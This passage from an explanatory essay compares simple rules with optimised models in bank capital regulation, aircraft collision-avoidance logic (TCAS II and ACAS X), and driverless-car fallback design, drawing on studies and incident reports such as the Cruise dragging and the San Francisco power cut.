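| Rated CCC to C (very risky) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

Over the whole portfolio, the model failed ten times as often as intended, partly because it required only about two thirds as much capital as the simpler rules. But when Aikman and colleagues rescaled the fixed weights to require the same average capital as the model, the fixed weights still did better.

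The model failed because it relied on a short span of past data. After several quiet years, its estimated default rates fell and so did the capital requirement, leaving the bank with too little capital when the next wave of defaults came. After the wave, the model required more capital than was needed. The problem is worse when losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme years are much more common than a bell curve implies. When a separate simulation made extreme years more common but kept the average and variance of losses fixed, the model's performance tended to deteriorate.

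With about 20 years of default data instead of five, the model came close to its target of one failure in 1,000 years. However, the simulation favours using longer data records because it draws every artificial history from the same pool of past decades. In a real economy that changes permanently, old data can be misleading.

The riskiest loans are the exception, because a fixed weight is safe only for loans like those its designers had in mind. Loans rated CCC to C default so often that a flat 8% capital requirement was often too little. The model took this into account and required two to three times as much capital as the simpler rules.

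Combining the two approaches worked best. The researchers set a floor under each estimated default rate at half its historical average. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated B or better, and the model generally required less capital than the fixed weights. For the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number of failures by about a third. The historical averages came from the same record used to generate the simulations, which gave the floor an advantage it would lose if future defaults followed a different pattern.

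### Eleven indicators and a short decision tree

Aikman and colleagues repeated the comparison of large banks with more data, using 11 indicators for 116 banks in 25 countries; 42 of the banks failed. For each indicator, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. A leverage ratio below 4.15% identified 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap was about 22 points for the risk-weighted ratio and about 14 for the net stable funding ratio, which uses a detailed set of weights to compare a bank's reliable funding with its hard-to-sell assets.

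The risk-weighted ratios in this test used the few broad categories of Basel I, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison cannot show whether the finer risk weighting of Basel II did worse in practice. The same limitation applies to the earlier result for global banks. The historical evidence compares leverage ratios with crude risk weights, and the case against elaborate models rests mainly on simulations.

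Banks fail for several reasons, so the researchers also built a decision tree of four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below about 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the stock-market value of its shares below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from financial institutions and markets? If so, clear it.
4. Are its loans more than about 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it; otherwise clear it.

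The tree flags the Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%, even though the bank scored well on the second and fourth. The American bank Wachovia passes, although its large holdings of risky mortgages, which none of the questions cover, helped to bring it down.

The tree identified 82% of failures but also flagged half of the survivors. If missed failures and false alarms matter equally, the leverage ratio alone did slightly better. The researchers also generated trees by algorithm and compared them with a regression on banks left out of the fitting. The regression did better with four indicators, but the trees generally did better with three. On this evidence, a tree is about as accurate as a regression, and its main advantage is that a supervisor can explain its classifications.

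### How banks respond to each rule

None of these tests accounts for gaming. Suppose two kinds of loan each need capital of 6 per 100, but a model estimates 4 for one and 8 for the other. The estimates are right on average, so a bank that holds equal amounts of each has enough capital. But shareholders usually want a bank to hold as little capital as it can, so the bank has a reason to hold only the first kind, which would leave it with 4 per 100 when it needs 6. The model's errors would no longer cancel out, because the bank would have picked the loans whose risk the model underestimates. Banks that build their own models can also choose the method that gives the lowest capital requirement.

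Haldane (2013), in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, presents evidence that something like this happened. At 17 large international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% in 2011. With such a fall, a bank that kept its risk-weighted capital ratio at 8% could have expanded its assets from 18 to 31 times its capital. Leverage rose steadily before the crisis while risk weights fell.

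Haldane finds it hard to believe that risk weights fell because banks' assets had become safer, given the losses that followed. He cites a 2012 survey in which 65% of banks said they were working to reduce their risk-weighted assets. When regulators asked banks to assess identical portfolios, risk weights for the same loans differed by a factor of three to five, and the capital required for one trading portfolio ranged from $1 to over $1,000. These differences could be honest errors, but they leave banks a lot of room to choose estimates that lower their capital requirements.

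A flat limit creates the opposite incentive, which is to hold riskier loans. Suppose safe loans need capital of 2 per 100 lent and risky loans need 8. A flat requirement of 5 is right for an equal mix. But risky loans pay more interest and require no extra capital under the flat limit, so the bank has a reason to hold only risky loans. It would then have capital of 5 per 100 when it needs 8.

The evidence for this second kind of gaming is weaker. The United States introduced a leverage limit in 1981, and a study of about 100 banking groups found that their average risk then rose. But risk rose as much at banks the limit did not constrain, so the limit may not have been the cause. A later Bank of England study of EU banks, summarised in Finadium's *BoE working paper*, concludes that a leverage limit can push the banks it constrains into riskier assets, but that the extra capital more than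 offsets the added risk.

### A good predictor can be a bad target

José De Gregorio responded to Haldane and Madouros at the original conference. He was sympathetic to simple rules, but in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (De Gregorio, 2012) he argues that the leverage ratio predicted failure mainly because most regulators had not limited it. Every bank had to meet the risk-weighted minimum, and a weak bank could do so by buying assets with low weights. The risk-weighted ratio then no longer distinguished weak banks from strong ones, and the weakness showed up in leverage. If regulators had limited leverage instead, he expects that risk-weighted capital would have been the better predictor.

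This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to manage it. AI developers could respond the same way to a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) partly tested this in *The more the merrier*, using 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio in North America, where regulators limited leverage before the crisis, but worse elsewhere. De Gregorio predicted this pattern, although Buckmann and colleagues caution that banks in the two regions may simply have faced different risks.

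De Gregorio's argument weakens the case for leverage limits but doesn't support risk weights. A limit can make every bank safer even if the ratio no longer shows which bank will fail next, so a ranking of predictors can't show which limit works best. The argument also casts doubt on any limit calibrated from the old data. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have best separated failures from survivors, and that preventing the largest banks' failures would have required a ratio above 7%, but most banks in their sample had no reason to manage that ratio.

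He also objected to the frisbee analogy. Simple rules work for dogs and billiard players because practice weeds out the bad ones, but large financial crises come only once or twice a century, so regulators get few chances to learn which simple rule works. He preferred a small number of simple limits, complemented by more complex rules, and suggested that supervisors look for trouble in measures on which no limit has been set.

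The BSA, which represents UK building societies, argued that regulators should use the leverage ratio as a cross-check on risk-weighted capital, not as a parallel requirement. Building societies mostly make mortgages, which have low risk weights, so a flat limit costs them more than most lenders. They have an interest in the outcome, but a flat limit does treat a cautious mortgage lender and a reckless business lender alike.

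### Using both limits

Haldane and Madouros had themselves proposed giving the two ratios equal status, to keep the simple rule's robustness while discouraging banks from taking too much risk. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and must meet both an 8% risk-weighted minimum and a 4% leverage minimum. The leverage minimum alone would let it hold 100 of business loans, and the risk-weighted minimum alone would let it hold any amount of government bonds. With both, it can hold at most 100 of assets, of which at most 50 can be business loans. The combination reduces the scope for gaming but doesn't remove it, because the bank can still choose the riskiest mortgages that qualify for the 50% weight or move risks off its balance sheet.

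Buckmann and colleagues tested the combination on the 2006 data, adding the net stable funding ratio as a third measure. They predicted failure for any bank that fell below at least one of three thresholds, and searched for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms at each hit rate. Up to a hit rate of 80%, the leverage ratio alone did just as well. Above that, the combination gave fewer false alarms, and each threshold could be lower. To catch 85% of the failures, the thresholds were:

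| Measure | Used alone | Used together |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Regulators probably care most about high hit rates, because the failure of a large bank costs far more than an unnecessary investigation. A combination of indicators fitted to known outcomes can't do worse on those outcomes than its best single indicator, since the search could set the other thresholds to zero. The results broadly held on data from 2005, but that test still concerns the same crisis.

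### The UK's proposed changes

By 2026 the UK had used both limits for years, and their relative effect on banks had changed. The leverage limit is stricter whenever a bank's average risk weight is below the leverage minimum divided by the risk-weighted minimum. With minimums of 3% and 8.5%, for example, that threshold is about 35%. The leverage limit therefore constrains more banks as average risk weights fall.

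The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), published in July, attributes the fall partly to safer lending. But it also reports growth in complex and opaque lending, where errors in risk weights are more likely and a leverage limit is most useful. It therefore proposes to keep both limits and to adjust the leverage rules:

- The basic minimum would fall from 3.25% to 3%, and a new buffer of 0.25% would take its place. Regulators could release the buffer in a crisis so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending.
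- The extra leverage buffer for the most important banks would rise from 35% to 50% of its risk-weighted equivalent, in line with international standards.
- A further buffer, which rises and falls with the credit cycle, would disappear from the leverage rules.

The third change corrects an unintended rise in the leverage requirement. In 2019 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decided to double the normal level of the cyclical buffer, and regulators reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. They made no matching reduction in the leverage rules, so the leverage requirement rose when the higher buffer took effect, especially for banks focused on UK lending. The Bank also says that the buffer's size depends on lending to households and businesses, whereas many of the banks subject to it mainly serve financial markets.

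The leverage limit began as the simple alternative to risk weights, but it now has its own buffers, exemptions and links to the risk-weighted rules. Because of this added complexity, a change to one limit tightened the other by mistake. Together, the proposals would lower the leverage ratio that large UK banks need to maintain by about 0.2 percentage points. Before consulting on the proposals, the Bank planned to check whether this would leave gaps in the protection of financial markets.

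## Aircraft collision warnings, where the optimised logic won

Pilots have little reason to exploit the rules of a collision-warning system, unlike banks, which change what they hold in response to capital rules. Radar also records how large numbers of aircraft move every day. Under these conditions, engineers developed an optimised replacement for a set of hand-written rules. In simulations, it produced fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts.

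### How TCAS II works

Regulators worldwide require large passenger aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which serves as a backup in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout fail. Its most urgent warnings, called resolution advisories, tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

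*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS II projects each encounter forward in a straight line. TCAS II divides the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed. If they are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, they have 30 seconds. It does a similar calculation for height, and issues an advisory if the aircraft could come too close in both distance and height within a threshold time.

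Aircraft don't always fly straight, so engineers added many rules for other cases. They tested the logic on simulated encounters, studied the failures and adjusted the rules by hand. By 2010 the system contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", and correcting one part could have unexpected effects elsewhere. The latest version, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

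TCAS II also gives many unnecessary alerts. More than 80% of its alerts occur when the aircraft are safely apart, according to *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014). In the United States, about half of recorded alerts involve aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other.

### Alert now or wait

In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its designers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a penalty to each undesirable event. A computer then derives the advice with the lowest expected penalty, which makes ACAS X a model-based rule.

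The underlying model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the cost of each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Dynamic programming finds the best action by starting at the last decision and working backwards. At each step it chooses the action that minimises

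cost of the action + Σ (probability of next state × lowest expected cost from that state).

Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course and 20 seconds apart. The system can alert the pilot now, or wait ten seconds and decide again. A near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An alert now leaves a 0.2% chance of a near-collision. If the system waits, there is a 70% chance that the intruder turns away and the danger ends. If the intruder does not turn away, an alert at that point leaves a 2% chance of a near-collision, and no alert leaves a 50% chance.

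If the danger remains at the later decision, alerting has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, compared with 0.50 for doing nothing, so the system should alert. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009. Alerting now has an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so the system should wait.

Waiting avoids the alert 70% of the time but raises the chance of a near-collision from 0.2% to 0.6%. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.001, the expected penalty would be 0.003 for alerting now and 0.0063 for waiting, so the system should alert at once. The designers' choice of penalties can matter as much as the probabilities.

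For ACAS X, a computer does this calculation in advance for a huge grid of heights, distances and speeds, and stores the expected costs in a table. Once a second during flight, the system looks up the expected cost of each advisory and selects the one with the lowest. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages the costs over several possible positions of the aircraft.

### The simulated comparison

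Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) compared ACAS X with TCAS II in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. They measured collision risk by running both systems on millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They measured alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy US airports and terminal areas.

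TCAS II reduced the probability of a near-collision to 3.60% of what it would have been with no system. ACAS X reduced it to 1.48%, which is 59% lower than with TCAS II. Near-collisions that happened only because the system intervened accounted for 1.62 percentage points of the TCAS II figure and 0.81 points of the ACAS X figure.

| Type of alert | Change from TCAS II to ACAS X |
|---|---|
| All alerts | 59% or 50% fewer |
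| Instructions to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals, such as "climb" after "descend" | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the intruder's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened instructions | 6% more |

The paper's figures for total alerts and reversals are 59% and 65% in the summary table, but 50% and 68% in the main text. Strengthened instructions became more common because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory it predicts will be safe and strengthens it only if necessary.

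The recordings come from a programme that monitors TCAS II advisories, so they may underrepresent encounters in which only ACAS X would alert. But Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer had earlier tested optimised logic on half a million encounters generated from radar data, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. It also alerted far less often than TCAS II in that test, in about 13% of encounters compared with 47.5%. The advantage in alerts later narrowed. Rosenkrans reports that by mid-2014 ACAS X was giving 30% to 40% fewer alerts than TCAS II, with 40% to 60% of TCAS II's near-collision risk.

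The first version in the 2013 study was much safer than TCAS II, but pilots would not have accepted it. It had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II and 54% more altitude crossings. In one encounter it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent the near-collision. It was optimal for the objective its designers had specified, but that objective did not adequately reflect what pilots could follow.

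The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite, effectively banning it. They also added a penalty for asking pilots to change their vertical speed sharply. The published results come from the ninth version, after 15 months of such adjustments.

### When pilots respond differently

ACAS X only advises pilots, so its performance depends on how they respond. Suppose pilots in the earlier example react slowly, so that a near-collision follows 20% of late alerts and 1% of early ones. The expected loss from waiting rises to 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, compared with 0.02 from alerting now, but a system designed for prompt pilots would still wait.

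Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured this effect. They optimised one version of the logic for pilots who respond to every advisory in the same way, and another for pilots whose responses vary. In the variable model, a pilot who has not responded to the first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second, for an average delay of five seconds. They then tested both versions and TCAS II with three kinds of simulated pilots.

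| Simulated pilots | Logic for fixed responses | Logic for variable responses | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 5.78 | 5.86 | 11.3 |
| Variable delay, may stop responding when the advice changes | 14.0 | 7.19 | 26.9 |
| Variable delay, may keep following the old advice when it changes | 9.31 | 6.45 | 20.6 |

*Near-collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters.*

The fixed-response logic had 142% more near-collisions with one kind of variable-response pilot than with the pilots it was designed for, and 61% more with the other. The variable-response logic did much better with both kinds and about as well with fixed-response pilots, where the difference of 0.08 is well within the simulation's margin of error. Its worst regret across the three rows is also 0.08, compared with 6.81 for the fixed-response logic.

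The designers assigned probabilities to different pilot responses, whereas robust control would have protected against the worst pilot in a stated set. Using probabilities had almost no downside when pilots were predictable. Even the logic with the wrong pilot model had fewer near-collisions than TCAS II in every row, so the modelling error reduced the advantage of optimisation without reversing it.

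In flight, the system also compares the aircraft's movement with its advice to update its estimate of whether the pilot is responding. But three pilot models don't cover everything that can happen in a cockpit. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS II and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

### Checking the optimised table

Simulations can miss rare failures, so *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) checked every state in a simplified model of an early version of ACAS X. From the worst starting position, the probability of a near-collision was about 7 in 10,000. It fell to about 2 in 100 million if the pilot always responded immediately, so almost all of the risk in the model came from late or missing responses.

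They also repeated the optimisation on a finer grid of heights and speeds, with the original penalties for alerts and near-collisions, and expected the result to be safer. Instead, the new logic gave fewer alerts and had a significantly higher probability of near-collision. It still scored better under those penalties, because the reduction in alerts outweighed the extra near-collisions. The original designers had chosen the penalties by intuition, and on the finer grid they produced a different balance between alerts and safety.

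Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then set a target for each performance measure and searched for costs that met all of them. On the finer grids, this reduced the probability of near-collision by about 17% without making the other measures worse.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived, for each advisory, the positions from which following it would always prevent a near-collision, and checked their proof with theorem-proving software. They assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the system knows both aircraft's positions exactly, and that the pilot follows the advice within a specified delay.

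They then compared these safe positions with the advice at about 649 billion points in the ACAS X table. With a three-second pilot delay, either the table's advice was safe or no advisory would have been safe at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice could lead to a near-collision that another advisory would have prevented. These percentages do not measure risk in flight, because the points are not equally likely to occur.

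In one case, two aircraft would have passed safely, but an instruction not to climb put them on course for a near-collision 20 seconds later. The designers set out to correct the main cause, an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet.

Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious than they looked, because ACAS X can change its advice as an encounter develops. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore counted only cases where a later advisory might come too late. Depending on the assumptions about pilots, this left between 32 million and 899 million cases, or at most 0.14% of the table. The paper calls the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because it did not cover positions between the grid points.

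### Did the hand-written rules have a proven bound?

No collision avoidance system can prevent every near-collision. For example, no advice will help if two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close to manoeuvre. A bound would have to exclude such cases and specify how pilots and intruders may behave.

TCAS II had no general bound of this kind. Confidence in it came from simulations and experience, and in the 2013 comparison it caused some near-collisions that would not otherwise have occurred. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) say in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that existing analyses of both TCAS and ACAS X had severely restricted how the intruder could move, which limited their safety guarantees. The FAA warns that a collision avoidance system alone "does not ensure safe separation in every case".

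TCAS II was not a simple rule either. Rosenkrans quotes an FAA contractor who said only a small number of people really understood its logic. The success of ACAS X is therefore evidence that optimisation can beat an elaborate set of hand-written rules, but it is little evidence of how optimisation compares with a simple rule or a bounded-error one.

As part of the effort to verify the optimised system, Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking the table's advice during flight and replacing it if another advisory was provably safe. This is the closest thing to a bounded-error rule in this case. It would guarantee safety in the encounters covered by the proof and leave the optimised advice in place elsewhere. However, a strict check could also reject advice that ACAS X would have corrected in time, which might bring back some unnecessary alerts.

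### Why optimisation was trustworthy here

The designers had many more relevant observations than an investor who estimates returns from 60 or 120 months of prices. Nine months of radar data contain many examples of how aircraft turn, climb and descend. But near-collisions are rare, so estimates of collision risk still depend on the model fitted to those data. Generating millions of encounters makes the simulation more precise, but it doesn't add behaviour that the radar never recorded. The evidence on alerts is more direct, because thousands of real encounters are available to replay.

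The task was also narrow. ACAS X gives only vertical advice, chooses from fewer than 20 advisories and looks less than a minute ahead. The physics of flight limits what an aircraft can do in that time, whereas a bank or an economy can change in many more ways.

The designers also tested the logic on models other than the one used to derive it, a kind of test that Doyle's optimal controller fails. The optimisation treated aircraft movements as random accelerations around a steady path, but the main safety test used the more detailed model fitted to US radar data. The designers checked the results with a European model and with recorded encounters.

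It also helped that the designers had an existing system, TCAS II, as a benchmark. They aimed to match or improve on it on every measure, so they could identify faults, such as the extra reversals, that the optimisation had not penalised enough. They addressed these faults through years of simulation, flight tests and review by international standards committees. Kochenderfer and colleagues had anticipated the need for this work in 2010, because engineers might not be able to understand an optimised table by reading it, so the safety community would have to gain confidence in the method that produced it.

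The system also needed less trust because its role was limited. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the system succeeded with regulators partly because it was explicitly designated as a last-resort safety net. Air traffic control still keeps aircraft apart, and the crew remains responsible for the flight.

### Adoption by 2026

According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, an air traffic research partnership, European planners had expected airlines to begin voluntarily adopting ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, between 2020 and 2023. European law has allowed it only since March 2025. FlightGlobal reports that aircraft there must have either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1 if they may carry more than 19 passengers or have a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes. In the United States, the FAA permits ACAS Xa alongside three versions of TCAS II. Airlines are installing ACAS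 Xa as they replace their electronics, but neither Europe nor the United States requires it.

Pressure to require ACAS Xa grew after an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says that the jet's TCAS II worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory, because it suppresses them near the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that ACAS Xa and its helicopter version, ACAS Xr, could together have significantly reduced the risk.

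The NTSB then recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory, according to The Air Current. But ACAS Xa also suppresses resolution advisories at low altitude, so changing the logic alone does not remove this gap. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories at lower altitudes. If so, it wants the change installed on every aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system, AIN (2026) reports.

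Congress has acted faster on the equipment that supplies ACAS X with data than on ACAS X itself. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in December 2026 congressional negotiators agreed to require many aircraft, including military ones, to start receiving other aircraft's broadcast positions by the end of 2031. At that point, 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the accident remained open.

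## Driverless cars and their fallback manoeuvres

Jeannin and colleagues' proposal to check ACAS X's advice during flight is an example of runtime monitoring. The best-known general version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unproven controller runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over while it can still recover the system. Similarly, complex software drives a driverless car, which stops or pulls over when something goes wrong. In San Francisco, a car carrying out one such fallback dragged a pedestrian along the street, and another fallback left cars standing in intersections across the city.

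### How a simple controller guards a complex one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to prove correct, and the other is slow but proven. The engineer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted, however faulty the fast program is.

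The backup needs to be simple because engineers have limited time for testing. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's model, in which a program's chance of working is e^(−*C*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity and *E* the effort spent on it. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, a single program fails 9.5% of the time. If three teams split the effort and the system takes a majority vote of their programs, it fails 16.7% of the time, because each program is much less reliable. Suppose instead that half the effort goes into a backup with a tenth of the complexity. If a perfect check decides when to use it and the two programs fail independently, both fail only 0.4% of the time.

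A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because the correct command may be unknown. Simplex therefore checks where a command would take the system. Engineers first identify the admissible states, which break no safety limit. They then find the recovery region, the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that region.

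Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks only twice a second, the main controller could accelerate between checks. At 2 metres per second squared, the car would cover 5.25 metres before the next check and reach 11 metres per second, from which it needs 12.1 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the simple controller whenever the wall is less than 17.35 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common method: shrinking the recovery region by the furthest the state could move in one time step.

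The same design can protect much more complicated machines. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's, and the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

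### When the guarantee holds

Simplex can make an unproven controller part of a bounded-error rule, but the bound requires more than a simple fallback. Engineers must have computed the recovery region correctly, the monitor must receive the true state, and the switch must be quick enough. The table shows what could happen if one of these conditions fails when the car was, or appeared to be, exactly 17.35 metres from the wall at the last check before braking.

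| Failure | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s |
| The road is wet and the brakes are half as strong as assumed | 7.8 m/s |
| The sensor overestimates the distance by 3 metres | 5.5 m/s |
| The brakes engage half a second late | 7.4 m/s |

A larger margin would protect against all three failures, but the simple controller would then take over more often. Similarly, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that when engineers compute switching rules in advance, the rules' guarantees are only as good as the calculation, and a calculation that is too restrictive makes the rules overcautious. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component.

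These conditions are much harder to meet on a city street, where the recovery region depends on what other drivers and pedestrians do, and stopping is not always safe. The industry calls the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the name is misleading, because the standard defining it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it.

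### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The times below are in seconds from the moment the car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian starts to cross against the signal |
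| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another fallback |
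| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car had accurately tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road, not because it recognised a person.

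At the moment of impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rule after a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

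Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman replies that the car would have had time to stop if it had reacted as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent itself calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would just have been enough. Exponent agrees with Koopman about the second movement, saying that an attentive human would have investigated before driving on.

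In Simplex terms, the monitor did not detect the true state. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not identify them. Pulling over may be reasonable when a pedestrian is beside the car, but not when she is underneath it. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, and the switch to the fallback took only a twentieth of a second.

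A slower response would have been safer. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. If, for example, waiting has a loss of 1 and driving on with someone trapped has a loss of 1,000, waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 0.1%. An estimate below that was not justified, because the car had just hit an object that it was programmed to treat as a pedestrian.

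Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make the car pull over so readily. The design reduced a frequent, visible nuisance but risked a rare, severe injury. Two years later, another company's cars caused trouble by waiting for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff give advice and do not take control.

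Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. A Waymo director quoted in The Voice of San Francisco said the cars had coped well at first, but by the evening the growing number of checks was overloading the remote staff. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

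At a later hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That is about one for every four or five dark traffic lights the cars crossed, although some stoppages may have had other causes. Officials also showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary cars. Waymo had told a state regulator in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

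The mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The power cut would have caused serious disruption anyway, since it also reduced the city's rail services. But the backlog of requests hampered the emergency response as well as traffic. According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing, Waymo acknowledged that the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers.

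### When every car is cautious at once

A confirmation check causes little delay when few cars need one. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 10 requests arrive each minute, a car rarely has to wait. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. If the cars sent half as many requests, 30 would arrive each minute and the backlog would not grow. Each car's request is still reasonable on its own, but it takes up staff time that other cars need.

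Average performance can hide this problem. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might be stationary 1% of the time because of a fallback. If the causes are unrelated, about 10 cars are stationary at any moment, and almost never more than 25. If all the fallbacks have the same cause, no cars are stationary 99% of the time and all 1,000 are stationary the other 1%. The average is 10 in both cases. But if the harm rises with the square of the number of stationary cars, because they also block each other and everyone else, the average harm is about 90 times as large in the second case.

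Stopping is a driverless car's equivalent of doing nothing, and its consequences depend on how many other cars are also stopped. A limit on the harm one stationary car can do is therefore not a useful limit for a fleet. The uncertainty set has to include events that affect many cars at once, and the definition of admissible states has to include requirements for the whole city, such as a clear route for fire engines.

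In the power cut, the main failure was that help came too late, because the fallback relied on remote staff and demand was high. Koopman notes that a backup driver in each Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and would probably also have reduced or prevented mass strandings. Such a driver is expensive but looks after only one car, so no car has to wait in a shared queue for help.

### Better information and graded fallbacks

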